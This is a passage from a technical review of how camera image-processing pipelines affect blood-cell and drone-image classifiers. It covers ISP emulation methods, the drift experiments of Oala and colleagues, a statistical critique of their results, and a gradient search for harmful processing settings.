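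The fitted model's output matches the camera's with an average PSNR of 25.4 dB and an average SSIM of 0.970. Scene averages range from 22.6 to 29.0 dB, which corresponds to typical errors of 19 down to 9 levels. These figures come from the pictures used for fitting, so they don't show how well the model would do on new ones. The model starts from demosaiced images and treats every pixel separately, with no sharpening or denoising. A test of a blood-cell classifier would therefore cover differences in colour and tone, but not in the sharpness of a nucleus or the graininess of the background.

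### A neural network in place of the chip

Some chips contain steps that no convenient formula can imitate. An older approach trains a neural network to copy the chip's behaviour and then uses the network's gradients in place of the chip's. Tseng, Yu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Black-box Image Processing using Differentiable Proxies* to find better settings for the Mali-C71, an ISP made by ARM, because they couldn't differentiate the chip itself.

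Their network takes the raw image plus one extra channel for each setting, filled with that setting's value. To train it, they ran the chip with 5,000 random combinations of settings, using the same raw image every time in one experiment and 5,000 image patches from a Google Pixel phone in another. They then froze the network's weights, searched for better settings by gradient descent, and loaded these into the real chip. Their supplement shows the fit with training curves and example pictures, which look similar to the chip's.

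This requires control over the chip, including the ability to feed it any raw image at any setting. A laboratory that has bought a finished microscope camera usually can't do that. It can still train a network on whatever pairs the camera produces, but the network will describe only the settings the laboratory has used.

*ReconfigISP* (2021) applies the idea to individual steps. It leaves steps that are already differentiable unchanged and trains a small network for each of the others to match the original algorithm's output on random images and settings. In the data model of Oala and colleagues, such a network could replace Menon's demosaicing method. It would provide a smooth gradient where the original jumps from one direction to another, but would only approximate the original near the jump.

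### Networks for several cameras

A third approach learns the whole mapping from photographs instead of working with the chip's settings. In *Uni-ISP*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained one network on photographs from five phones: an iPhone 14 Pro Max, a Pixel 6 Pro, a Huawei P40, a Galaxy S20 and a Xiaomi Mi 12. Most of the network is shared by all five. A short list of learned numbers for each phone adapts the network to that phone's style, so changing the list changes which phone it imitates.

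The training data, called FiveCam, consist of 2,464 pairs of raw and finished images of about 500 scenes. Li and colleagues mounted the phones together and triggered them at the same moment. On test pictures, the network reproduced the phones' output at 29.2 dB, or a typical error of 9 levels. The best earlier method they retrained on the same data reached 26.7 dB.

Before the network runs, Li and colleagues apply the white balance that the phone recorded, so the 29.2 dB figure leaves out any error in predicting it. They also convert the raw image to XYZ, a standard colour space that doesn't depend on the sensor. The network receives the exposure time, sensitivity setting and f-number as well as the image.

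Li and colleagues also train the network to turn one phone's picture into another's, which is close to emulation. The target comes from a different lens in a slightly different position, so the two pictures don't line up. The researchers warped one picture onto the other, but warping blurs fine detail, and a network trained directly on the warped pictures would learn to blur too. So they compared the colours of the network's output with the warped picture and its sharpness with the original. Fitting a model to each camera's own pairs of raw and finished images avoids this problem, because both images in a pair come from the same exposure.

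*Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (Afifi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returns to separate steps, with small networks that choose the constants for each picture. The largest version of its model, trained on 2,619 images, reaches 27.6 dB on 400 test images from a Samsung S24 phone, compared with 25.5 dB for the best single large network. This shows that a chain of understandable steps can imitate a complicated rendering better than a single large network can. The target images were produced by the photo-editing program Adobe Lightroom rather than by the phone, so the result doesn't measure how well a model can copy Samsung's processing.

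Their training method also addresses the problem that one step can do another's job. For example, one penalty keeps the average brightness constant during global tone mapping, so that only the gain step can change it. These constraints make each step do what its name suggests. But the designers chose them, so the constraints still don't show how Lightroom or a phone divides up the processing.

Afifi and colleagues also retrained the five finishing steps in other orders. On the Samsung images, the fit fell from 26.6 dB to between 24.7 and 25.7 dB. On another dataset, putting gamma first gave the best result by 0.3 dB. Since gradient descent can't rearrange the steps, someone fitting an unknown camera may have to try several orders.

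| Work | What it imitates | Data | Reported fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | A camera's colours and tones, scene by scene | 195 pairs across eight scenes | 25.4 dB on the fitted pictures |
| Tseng and colleagues | An ARM chip at any setting | Chip output at 5,000 random settings | Example pictures and training curves |
| Li and colleagues | Five phones | 2,464 pairs | 29.2 dB on test pictures |
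| Afifi and colleagues | Lightroom's version of Samsung raw images | 2,619 pairs for training | 27.6 dB on test pictures |

The figures suggest that current methods typically have an error of roughly 9 to 14 levels, but they can't be used to rank the methods, because the scenes, cameras and targets all differ. For comparison, raising gamma from 2.2 to 2.4 in the model of Oala and colleagues shifts a mid-grey patch by 8 levels. With fits of this quality, it would be hard to distinguish two vendors whose processing differs only by that much.

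### Processing that changes from picture to picture

So far θ has been one fixed list of constants. But many cameras set these values by analysing each picture, so the processing is P(x, θ(x)), where θ(x) is a rule that turns the raw image x into settings. A single fitted θ can only reproduce an average of these settings.

Automatic white balance is the most common case. If the camera raises its red gain by 10 per cent from one slide to the next, the red value of the light grey patch above rises by about 8 levels. During fitting, the laboratory can read the gains from the raw file, as Li and colleagues do. During emulation it can't, because the first laboratory's raw images never went through the second camera and so don't record the gains that camera would have applied. The tester has to model the second camera's white-balance rule or try a range of gains. The easiest solution is to lock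 the white balance on the microscope, provided the laboratory also keeps it locked in everyday use.

Local tone mapping brightens dark regions and darkens bright ones separately, so the same raw value can produce different finished values in different parts of a picture, which no single tone curve can reproduce. Afifi and colleagues use a network to predict a coarse grid of tone curves for each picture, and the curves vary smoothly across the picture. Phones may also recognise the type of scene, such as a night view or a portrait, and switch settings. A model fitted to daytime photographs would then be wrong for night ones, even for pixels with the same raw values.

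Merging several frames is harder to model, because x doesn't contain all the information. For *LC-ISP Benchmark*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2026) photographed 1,000 scenes with an iPhone 16 Pro on a tripod. They paired a single raw frame from the live preview with the phone's finished photo, which combines several frames. Both come from the same sensor and line up exactly, and the dataset contains nearly 54,000 pairs of image patches. Even so, the best of seven networks reached only 25.4 dB. Some of that error is probably unavoidable, since the merged frames contain less noise and a wider range of brightness than the single frame.

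*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) warns that a phone's "raw" photographs may already have passed through some stages of its ISP, and that no phone was known to give direct access to the full chain. Apple's ProRAW files, for example, have already undergone demosaicing, denoising across several frames and white balance, according to Chen and colleagues. A model fitted to such files covers only the stages that follow.

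The same paper cites reports that phones of the same model can contain different ISPs, so a fit to one phone may not hold for another of the same model. A microscope camera is easier to fit if it takes single exposures and lets the user fix its settings. The fit then holds for those settings, and the laboratory has to repeat it after a software update that changes the processing.

### When only the finished image exists

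Many laboratories have labelled JPEGs but no raw images. They can try to reconstruct a raw image from each JPEG and pass the result through the second camera's model. Zhao and colleagues distinguish blind methods, which use only the finished picture, from methods that also use a little raw information saved at the time of capture. Methods of the second kind are usually more accurate, but they cannot be used on an archive that lacks this information.

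The finished picture has lost information in several ways. Clipping turns every value above the maximum into white, and no method can recover those pixels' original brightness. Rounding merges neighbouring raw values. With a gamma of 2.2 and a 12-bit sensor, one level of an 8-bit picture covers about 35 raw levels near white and about 2 at a tenth of the picture's maximum value. JPEG compression discards more, and the camera's denoising may have removed faint texture along with the noise.

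The network of Li and colleagues also works backwards, from the finished picture to XYZ values proportional to light. It reaches 32.7 dB in this direction, which isn't directly comparable with its forward result of 29.2 dB because the scales differ. The typical error is 0.023 on a linear scale from 0 to 1. An error of that size would be nearly half the signal in a dark nucleus with a true value of 0.05, although errors in dark areas may well be smaller than average.

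A raw reconstruction that looks accurate can still produce an inaccurate picture when a different camera model processes it, because the new tone curve may magnify small errors. Zhao and colleagues address a similar problem for photographers who want to re-edit old pictures. During training, they pass both the true and the reconstructed raw image through a simple differentiable ISP with random exposure, white balance, colour and tone settings, and penalise differences between the results. This improves the re-edited pictures by up to 1.5 to 2 dB but makes the raw values slightly less accurate, which is a sensible trade for emulation.

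Most methods don't attempt to undo demosaicing and denoising, so the reconstructed image usually has three full colour channels and little noise. The first camera's edges and smoothing therefore remain in the image, and the second camera's demosaicing and denoising have no realistic input. At best, such a test covers colour and tone. Its images also don't meet Oala and colleagues' definition of physically faithful images, which have to start from a real raw image.

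In *All You Need is RAW*, Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021) convert finished pictures to raw images and back before classifying them, to remove deliberate manipulations. They do this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled finished photographs, so the approach works at scale. But they don't try to make the pictures look like the output of another vendor's camera.

### Classifier tests on fitted models

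No published study appears to have fitted a model to a vendor's ISP and then measured an ordinary classifier's accuracy on ordinary images processed by that model. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) come closest in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, which uses neural networks to imitate car-camera chips and passes their output to a classifier. However, they study deliberately manipulated images, and they found that a network can produce pictures that look right and still have inaccurate gradients. Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues (2019), in *ISP4ML*, trained ImageNet classifiers on the output of a configurable software ISP they had written themselves.

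Such a study would need little new material. Oala and colleagues have already published labelled raw images of blood cells. A laboratory with another microscope could fit a model to its own unlabelled pairs, keep some back to measure the model's error, and run the published images through the fitted model. To check the predicted accuracy, it would also need a modest set of labelled images from its own microscope.

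## What happens to a classifier when only the processing changes?

Oala and colleagues had no fitted model of a vendor's camera, so they measured the effect of processing with their twelve textbook pipelines. They trained networks on pictures from one pipeline and tested them on pictures from all twelve, an experiment they call drift synthesis. When the pipeline changed, a blood-cell classifier lost an average of two percentage points of accuracy, and a network that finds cars in drone pictures lost an average of six points on a different metric. The changes were fairly small, because all twelve pipelines use the same colour and tone settings.

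### Two sets of raw images

The first dataset, Raw-Microscopy, has 940 pictures of single white blood cells, each 256 by 256 pixels. The slides came from a commercial supplier and show the blood of healthy people. One trained cytologist labelled all the cells, viewing them in random order. The classes are very uneven, even though the team deliberately looked for rare types:

| Class | Images |
|---|---|
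| Typical lymphocyte | 230 |
| Segmented neutrophil | 216 |
| Monocyte | 191 |
| Smudge cell or debris | 163 |
| Eosinophil | 54 |
| Atypical lymphocyte | 30 |
| Unclear | 30 |
| Basophil | 18 |
| Band neutrophil | 8 |

The raw images of cells are partly constructed. Each combines separate blue, green and red exposures, which the microscope took through filters at 450, 525 and 620 nanometres, so no sensor recorded it in that form. Before discarding pixels, software rescaled each colour to match the light that a Bayer mosaic's filters let through. The stage drifted by only 0.4 pixels per hour, so exposures taken within a few minutes of each other line up well.

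Each picture also comes in six darker versions that simulate dim light. According to the datasheets in the paper's appendix, software generated these from the originals using a calibrated model of the sensor, although the dataset record describes them as measured.

The second dataset, Raw-Drone, has 548 tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, cut from just twelve photographs. A drone with an ordinary Bayer sensor took them from a height of 250 metres, where one pixel covers six centimetres of ground. Oala and colleagues marked the cars by hand and kept only tiles that contain at least part of one. The tiles don't overlap, but a car can straddle a border. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, lying parallel to the grid, has a more than one-in-three chance of doing so.

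### Training on one pipeline, testing on twelve

For the blood cells, Oala and colleagues used ResNet18, a small image classifier pretrained on everyday photographs from ImageNet, and changed its final layer to give nine outputs. For the cars, they used a U-Net++, a version of the U-Net, to label every pixel as car or background. They trained both networks for 100 epochs, or passes through the training pictures, with the usual random variations added to the pictures. All other settings stayed the same across pipelines.

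The experiment used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the images into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. With twelve pipelines and five folds, this produces 60 trained networks per task. Testing each network on all twelve pipelines gives a grid of 144 scores, each averaged over the five folds. The training and test pipelines match in 12 of these scores and differ in the other 132.

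The score for the blood cells is accuracy, the share of correct answers. For the cars it is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both the network and the human labeller mark as car divided by the number that at least one of them marks. A perfect match scores 1.

| Task | Same pipeline as in training | Another pipeline | Common Corruptions, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (accuracy) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
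| Cars (IoU) | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The last column comes from a standard form of augmentation testing, which Oala and colleagues ran for comparison.

The example command for this experiment in *raw2logit* doesn't match the published settings. It trains for five epochs at a tenth of the published learning rate, and its option "iso 0.01" appears to select a much darker version of the images. The paper gives no brightness level for this experiment. The brightness setting is worth checking first when repeating the experiment, because the choice of denoiser matters more in noisy images.

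### What the two averages hide

The blood-cell classifiers performed well with eleven of the twelve test pipelines. The exception was ma,s,me, which combines Malvar's demosaicing, the sharpening filter and the median filter. Oala and colleagues call the performance loss from this pipeline critical and the other losses mild. No single algorithm can have caused the critical loss alone, because each of the three also occurs in pipelines that did little harm. Pipelines that differ from ma,s,me in only one step caused no comparable loss, so a tester who swaps one step at a time could miss a harmful combination.

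In the rankings that Oala and colleagues publish, the network trained on the test pipeline came first for only three of the twelve pipelines for blood cells and five for cars. If a mismatch between training and testing were the main source of error, it should have come first for all of them. The networks trained on ma,u,ga (Malvar, unsharp masking, Gaussian blur) came first on seven of the twelve blood-cell test sets. Apart from ma,s,me, then, how well a network had turned out mattered at least as much as whether its pipeline matched the test.

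The pattern is clearer for the car networks. Those trained on pictures made with bilinear demosaicing and unsharp masking did badly on pictures made with Menon's method and the sharpening filter, and vice versa. Changing only the demosaicer also had a measurable effect. Networks trained on the bi,s,me pipeline scored 0.70 on that pipeline, 0.67 when Malvar's method replaced bilinear interpolation, and 0.66 when Menon's did.

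A loss of six points in IoU can't be compared directly with a loss of two points in accuracy. At this scale a car measures about 75 by 30 pixels, so a predicted outline that is one pixel too small on every side has an IoU of only 0.91. Demosaicing and sharpening both change edges. The average loss could come from slightly different outlines, from missed cars or from both, and the difference matters a lot to someone counting cars. The hand-drawn labels are also least reliable at the edges.

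Overall accuracy can hide failures on rare cell types. If a new pipeline made the classifier miss all 18 basophils and changed nothing else, accuracy would fall by 0.019, nearly as much as the average loss. There are only eight band neutrophils, so most test folds contain one or two. That is too few to show whether processing affects how well the classifier distinguishes band from segmented neutrophils, which differ in the shape of the nucleus.

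### How certain is a loss of two points?

Each fold has 188 blood-cell images for testing. For an accuracy of 0.82, the standard error, or typical error due to chance in the selection of images, is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 188) = 0.028,

which is more than the loss itself. Taking all five folds together covers 940 images and reduces the standard error to about 0.0125.

These figures overstate the uncertainty about the loss, however, because the same network classifies the same cells before and after the change, and an unusually difficult set of cells lowers both scores. The uncertainty depends on how many answers change. If a share a of the images goes from right to wrong and a share b from wrong to right, the loss is a − b, and its standard error over all 940 images is about √((a + b)/940). If a is 0.04 and b is 0.02, for example, the loss is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.008, so it would probably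 be real.

Oala and colleagues report average scores but not a and b, which would also be useful in themselves. If a laboratory switched cameras, accuracy might fall by only two points while six, or even twenty, in every hundred cells were classified differently.

A more serious problem with the car results is that the training and test tiles probably came from the same photographs. The datasheet describes all splits into training and test images as random and mentions no grouping by photograph. The 548 tiles came from twelve photographs, about 46 from each, and four fifths of them went into training. A typical test tile would then have about 36 tiles from the same photograph in the training set, with the same light, the same ground and perhaps the other half of the same car.

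The scores of 0.71 and 0.65 are therefore probably higher than they would be on new photographs. The comparison between pipelines is still fair for these twelve scenes, since the test tiles are the same each time, but the result could differ for other scenes. A network that has learned the look of one car park may be less affected by a change in sharpening than a network not trained on it, or more affected because it relies on fine details of the surface. Repeating the experiment with whole photographs held back would show which is true, although twelve is a small number to split.

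The equivalent check isn't possible for the blood cells with the published data. The cells come from larger images of several smears, but to protect the donors, the dataset doesn't include which smear each cell came from. Cells from one donor may therefore be in both the training and test sets. All the slides come from the same source, and Oala and colleagues assume they were stained similarly.

### The comparison with Common Corruptions

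Common Corruptions, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, damages finished pictures in standard ways, each at five levels of severity. Oala and colleagues left out effects such as fog, snow and frost, which have nothing to do with a camera's processing. They kept ten effects: four kinds of noise, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, elastic distortion, and changes in contrast, brightness and saturation.

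They conclude that corruption causes losses more than thirteen times as large as those from a change of pipeline for blood cells, and more than four times as large for cars. These ratios are sensitive to rounding because they divide by a small number. The rounded scores are compatible with any ratio from 9 to 27 for blood cells and from 3.1 to 4.4 for cars. The project's code page, *raw2logit*, gives the range as "ten to four times".

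The scores in the corruption test are also slightly inconsistent. The appendix lists an average score for the networks from each training pipeline. For the blood cells, the mean of those twelve averages is 0.61, not 0.55. If the averages include the uncorrupted pictures, removing these gives 0.59. With the higher figures, the loss would be 0.21 to 0.23 instead of 0.27, and the ratio would fall to about eleven. The corruptions still do far more damage than the twelve pipelines.

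But the size of the gap depends on how the corruptions and the pipelines were chosen. Severity 3 is the middle of the benchmark's scale and does not correspond to any particular camera. Using severity 1 or 5, which the appendix also covers, would have produced a different headline result. Three of the ten corruptions change brightness, contrast or saturation, and the twelve pipelines do not differ in these. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing changes in colour and tone with changes in edges and noise.

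Oala and colleagues acknowledge that pipelines and corruptions can't be compared like for like. They publish a chart that pairs pipelines with similar-looking corruptions, but stress that the pairings rest on visual impression rather than measurement. They also note that the differences between two pipelines concentrate in certain parts of a picture, while corruptions spread over all of it. No choice of severity would remove this difference, which supports the modest conclusion that a corruption score can't predict the loss from a new ISP. The ratios of thirteen and four don't strengthen that conclusion, because nobody knows how often a real change of camera resembles either test.

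### What physical faithfulness guarantees

The argument for the pipelines rests on their being physically faithful. Formally, let X be the set of raw images and P′ a data model. A test image v′ is physically faithful with respect to P′ if

v′ ∈ P′[X],

where P′[X] is the set of all finished images that P′ can make from raw images in X. The definition has a sound core. A raw image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values and the finished picture has 196,608, three for each pixel. A pipeline with fixed settings can therefore produce only a tiny part of all possible colour pictures. If someone adds independent random noise to all three colours of a finished picture, the result almost certainly falls outside that part.

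Taken literally, though, the condition is too strict. Saving a picture with 256 levels per colour changes nearly every value slightly, which moves the picture out of the set because the model of Oala and colleagues doesn't round. Even an ordinary photograph from a camera that follows their seven steps perfectly would fail. In practice, the condition would need a tolerance for distance from the set, which the definition doesn't include.

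It is also too permissive, because some corruptions count as faithful under a suitable P′. For example, suppose a tester multiplies all the values in a finished picture by 1.2 and clips them at 1. In the data model's formulas, multiplying all three white-balance gains by 1.2^2.2, or 1.49, gives exactly the same picture, because the steps between white balance and gamma correction pass the factor on unchanged. The picture is therefore faithful with respect to a pipeline with higher gains, though not the original one. Gains a hundred times higher would turn most pictures almost completely white, and these would also count as faithful.

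So the definition separates possible pictures from impossible ones, given a data model, but it contains no information about which pictures a laboratory is likely to receive. For that, the tester needs to know how common each kind of processing is. If a share π₁ of the cameras that a classifier will meet use pipeline 1, a share π₂ use pipeline 2 and so on, and the classifier's accuracy on them is A₁, A₂ and so on, its expected accuracy is

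π₁A₁ + π₂A₂ + … .

The average of 0.80 gives equal weight to every pipeline other than the training one, but there is no reason to think that Menon's method followed by unsharp masking and a median filter is as common in microscopes as bilinear interpolation with a Gaussian blur. A laboratory with one new camera needs the accuracy for that camera rather than the average. That accuracy would be close to 0.82 for most of the twelve pipelines and much lower for ma,s,me.

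Aversa motivates the same experiment with the example of a model that learns from iPhone pictures and then does much worse on Samsung phone pictures. The twelve pipelines don't test that case.

### Choosing between classifiers

A developer often wants to pick the most robust of several trained networks. Oala and colleagues argue that unfaithful test images can lead to the wrong choice. They rank the networks from the twelve training pipelines twice, first by average score across the test pipelines and then by average score across the corruptions. The table gives both scores, with the rank in brackets.

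| Trained on | Cells: pipelines | Cells: corruptions | Cars: pipelines | Cars: corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bi,s,ga | 0.81 (7) | 0.58 (11) | 0.68 (2) | 0.57 (2) |
| bi,s,me | 0.81 (4) | 0.59 (9) | 0.67 (3) | 0.54 (7) |
| bi,u,ga | 0.79 (11) | 0.62 (3) | 0.61 (12) | 0.46 (12) |
| bi,u,me | 0.81 (5) | 0.63 (1) | 0.65 (9) | 0.48 (11) |
| ma,s,ga | 0.80 (10) | 0.62 (6) | 0.66 (8) | 0.60 (1) |
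| ma,s,me | 0.83 (1) | 0.62 (4) | 0.67 (4) | 0.55 (4) |
| ma,u,ga | 0.82 (3) | 0.59 (10) | 0.68 (1) | 0.55 (6) |
| ma,u,me | 0.83 (2) | 0.61 (7) | 0.66 (7) | 0.54 (8) |
| me,s,ga | 0.80 (8) | 0.60 (8) | 0.64 (11) | 0.57 (3) |
| me,s,me | 0.81 (6) | 0.63 (2) | 0.65 (10) | 0.55 (5) |
| me,u,ga | 0.79 (12) | 0.58 (12) | 0.67 (5) | 0.51 (10) |
| me,u,me | 0.80 (9) | 0.62 (5) | 0.67 (6) | 0.53 (9) |

The two top-three lists have no entry in common for the blood cells and one (bi,s,ga) for the cars. Oala and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of test lead to different choices.

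The overlap is weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings of twelve candidates would share none of their top three 38% of the time and exactly one 49% of the time. The results are what one would expect from unrelated rankings, but that could simply mean that neither ranking is reliable, because many candidates are practically tied. For example, the blood-cell network that came first in the pipeline test, ma,s,me, is fourth under corruptions with 0.62, and the winner there has 0.63.

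Across the whole lists, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.12 for the blood cells and 0.24 for the cars. With only twelve pipelines, a correlation below about 0.59 could plausibly be due to chance, so the true relationship could be anything from mildly negative to fairly strong. Both tests rank the same pipeline last for each dataset, (me,u,ga) for the cells and (bi,u,ga) for the cars.

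First place in the blood-cell ranking also seems to depend on a single test set. The networks trained on ma,s,me came first on only one of the twelve test pipelines, their own. The other networks did badly on that pipeline, which gave the ma,s,me networks the highest average. Without it, the networks trained on ma,u,ga, which came first on seven pipelines, might well have ranked first overall. A developer whose customers don't use anything like ma,s,me should probably prefer ma,u,ga.

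The car results support the claim of Oala and colleagues better than their own argument does. Under corruptions, the six training pipelines with the sharpening filter rank 1st to 5th and 7th. They average 0.56, against 0.51 for the six with unsharp masking. A split at least this extreme, in favour of either method, would occur in about one in 230 random orderings. In the pipeline test, both groups average 0.66. A developer who relied on corruptions would therefore choose the sharpening filter for a benefit that disappears when the pipeline changes.

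A likely reason is noise. Before denoising, the filter multiplies independent noise in neighbouring pixels by √29, or about 5.4, whereas a typical unsharp mask roughly doubles it. Networks trained on the noisier pictures may have learned to ignore noise, which four of the ten corruptions add. But the pattern needs confirming, because it doesn't appear in the blood-cell results and striking patterns are easier to find when one looks for them after seeing the results. Five of the six also ranked in the top six on uncorrupted pictures from their own pipeline, so part of their lead doesn't come from resisting corruption.

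The pipeline test uses the same twelve sets of pictures for all networks, whereas the corruption test apparently gives each network damaged pictures from its own training pipeline. The corruption ranking therefore depends on the quality of the pictures as well as the quality of the network, so the two rankings could differ even if faithfulness had no effect.

### Do faithful tests agree with each other?

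Rankings of classifiers often change from one test to another. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 ImageNet classifiers on pictures from an image generator that could add effects such as snow in gradual steps. The dataset covers 14 kinds of change at five strengths, and the ranking depended on both the kind and the strength. For example, one classifier may stay accurate in light snow and fail suddenly in heavy snow, while another loses accuracy steadily from the start.

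The different rankings are therefore weaker evidence that unfaithful pictures do harm. If the order can change between two strengths of the same effect, it can also change between severity 3 and severity 1 of the same corruption, or between two groups of faithful pipelines. To isolate the effect of faithfulness, one would have to show that rankings from two separate sets of faithful pipelines agree with each other and that the corruption ranking disagrees with both. Oala and colleagues could have started by comparing the rankings from their five folds.

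Even photographs from real cameras don't guarantee a stable ranking of exposure methods. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a benchmark that prints ImageNet pictures and photographs the prints under different lights. The benchmark compares a camera's automatic exposure with Lens, a method that picks the exposure at which the classifier is most confident. On 20 pictures from the original benchmark, classifiers were right 49.0% of the time with Lens and 28.4% with automatic exposure. Yuan and colleagues printed the same 20 pictures again and photographed them in four ways, with different print sizes and zoom settings. Classifiers were then more accurate with automatic exposure in all four cases, by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points.

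With 20 pictures, leads of that size amount to a tie, but a lead of 20 points had disappeared. The setup also affected the scores themselves, which for automatic exposure ranged from 54% with small prints to 88% with large prints and a closer view. All of these pictures came from a real camera and would count as physically faithful. The experiment changes how people took the pictures, not how a chip processed them, so it doesn't contradict the results for the twelve pipelines. It does show that a developer who tests on real photographs can still choose the wrong method if the test differs from everyday use in some other way.

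In their discussion, Oala and colleagues say they wanted enough data to demonstrate the method and did not set out to build a benchmark. They object to using augmentation for testing and model selection, but not for training. They also suggest matching networks to known pipelines instead of looking for a network that is best on average. Their grid suits this because a developer can use it to find the best candidate for a given camera, provided that one of the twelve pipelines resembles the camera's own.

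### When colour and tone change too

Later experiments indicate that the fixed colour and tone settings of the twelve pipelines keep the losses small. In *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) took raw phone photographs of ImageNet pictures from twelve classes shown on a screen. They trained a classifier on images from one standard processing chain, then tested it with one stage at a time replaced or removed. Changes to colour and tone had the largest effect. Accuracy fell by 56.0% without white balance and by 49.2% without the tone step.

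These changes are extreme, since no manufacturer sells a camera that leaves its pictures green or shows them without gamma correction. They indicate the most a fault in these stages could do, not the difference between two vendors. Replacing the colour or tone algorithm with another also caused significant losses, and is closer to what happens when a laboratory changes cameras. For instance, Kim and colleagues replaced a white balance that assumes the average colour of a scene is grey with one that treats the brightest area as white. On a blood smear the two could differ noticeably, because the stained cells shift the average colour towards purple while the brightest area is usually empty glass.

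In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also varied the strength of each change. They tested models that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They changed one property of the processing at a time and kept the scene, the task and the robot's position the same. Exposure had the largest effect. The robots did well within a limited range around the usual setting but failed almost completely when the picture was much too dark or too bright. Contrast had a similar effect, with performance dropping abruptly when contrast was very low or very high. The number of brightness levels mattered least, and most models still worked with only eight levels per colour.

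Liu and colleagues used simulated images, and for one of the two environments they reconstructed the raw images from finished ones. Their task was also robotic grasping, not blood-cell classification. Their results still raise the possibility that a classifier tolerates changes up to a certain point and then fails. If so, its average loss depends mostly on how many of the test settings lie beyond that point. Twelve pipelines with identical exposure, white balance and gamma can't show where that point is for any of these three settings.

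How a network is trained also affects how much accuracy it loses when the processing changes. Liu and colleagues found that models whose training included varied pictures were less sensitive to colour changes. ResNet18 is small by current standards, and in each fold it trained on only 752 cell pictures, all processed in one style apart from the usual random variations. The two-point loss may therefore not hold for other networks and pictures. A larger network with more varied training might lose less, or it might start from a higher accuracy and have more to lose.

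The best processing can differ from one picture to the next. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) describes a system that chooses the processing steps for each raw image to help a program detect objects. Its evaluation divided low-light photographs into three groups by the pipeline the system had chosen, and each group gave the best results with its own pipeline. For example, noisy pictures taken at high sensitivity benefited from weaker colours, because this also weakens coloured noise, while colour correction was the better choice at low sensitivity. Similarly, in the experiment with blood cells, a pipeline that helps with pale cells and harms dark ones could leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so a tester should also compare the scores for each cell type and brightness level.

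## What do gradients through the processing chain add to a test?

With the parametrized data model, researchers can calculate how the classifier's error changes with each of the 78 adjustable numbers. They can follow these gradients to settings that nobody chose in advance, so they are not limited to swapping one textbook algorithm for another. Oala and colleagues use the gradients for what they call drift forensics, in which they keep the classifier fixed and change the processing until the classifier does badly. They also use them for drift optimization, in which they train the processing and the classifier together so that the processing suits the task.

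### One update of the search

The search for harmful settings looks for new constants θ̃ that minimise

λ‖V − Ṽ‖² − L(Ṽ, Y).

V stands for the finished images made with the original constants θ, Ṽ for the images made from the same raw data with θ̃, and Y for the labels. L is the classifier's loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Because L has a minus sign, raising the loss lowers the expression. The first term adds up the squared differences between the two sets of images and multiplies the sum by λ, so a larger λ keeps the search closer to the original images.

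For each update, the program processes a batch of labelled raw images twice, once with θ and once with θ̃. It runs the second version through the classifier, calculates both terms, and works backwards through the classifier and the camera steps to get the slope of the expression with respect to each constant. It then moves each constant slightly in the direction that lowers the expression. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the same constants apply to every image.

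In an invented example, only the black level can change, and all four offsets rise together by δ. The loss rises by 20δ, and the penalty at the chosen λ is 1,000δ². Each update reduces 1,000δ² − 20δ, whose slope is 2,000δ − 20. At the start the two sets of images are identical, so the penalty's slope is zero and the loss alone determines the direction. With a step size of 0.0001, the first update moves δ to 0.002, the second to 0.0036 and the third to 0.0049. The steps shrink as the penalty grows, and δ settles at 0.01, where the loss is 0.2 higher than at the start. Halving λ would double both the final δ and the increase in loss.

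Phan and colleagues also send gradients back through a model of the ISP, but they use them to alter individual raw images so that a classifier misclassifies them. Oala and colleagues look for one group of settings that harms the classifier's performance across the whole dataset, without changing the raw images.

### The riskiest steps

Oala and colleagues ran the search for 20 epochs at several values of λ, allowing changes either to all the constants or to one processing step at a time. Accuracy on the blood cells fell as λ decreased. Changing all the constants together lowered accuracy the most. Among the single steps, changes to black level correction and denoising lowered it the most.

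The size of the change in the pictures was a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. At one setting (given in the paper as ℓ₂ = 10⁻⁵, though it must be a value of λ), the search over denoising changed the pictures almost twice as much as the search over the black level but reduced accuracy by about a third less. Per unit of change, the black level therefore reduced accuracy nearly three times as much, probably because an error in it mostly affects dark areas such as the stained nuclei. Sharpening changed the pictures without reducing accuracy at all.

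The network that marks cars was harmed less, perhaps simply because the two searches were not equally strong. The car network has a different loss function, so the same λ gives a different balance between harm and image change. Oala and colleagues instead suggest that classification is inherently discontinuous, while "inverse problems", among which they count segmentation, have more stable solutions. But deciding whether each pixel belongs to a car is also classification. The earlier results don't favour their explanation either, since the car network was no steadier than the blood-cell classifier when the pipeline changed.

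### A small change can still be an implausible one

Nothing in the objective ensures that the settings the search finds are plausible changes of the kind a different camera's ISP might cause, though Oala and colleagues describe them that way. The formulas allow nearly every constant to take any real value, and the only restraint is the squared change in the picture, which has little to do with the ISPs that vendors sell.

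For a uniform grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels with a value of 0.20 before gamma correction, raising γ from 2.2 to 2.4 brightens every pixel by about eight levels out of 255 and adds a penalty of 179λ. Two vendors might well differ by this much. Setting the black level 0.01 too high darkens every pixel by about three levels and adds a penalty of 24λ. The second penalty is seven times smaller, although a manufacturer would consider only the second change a fault.

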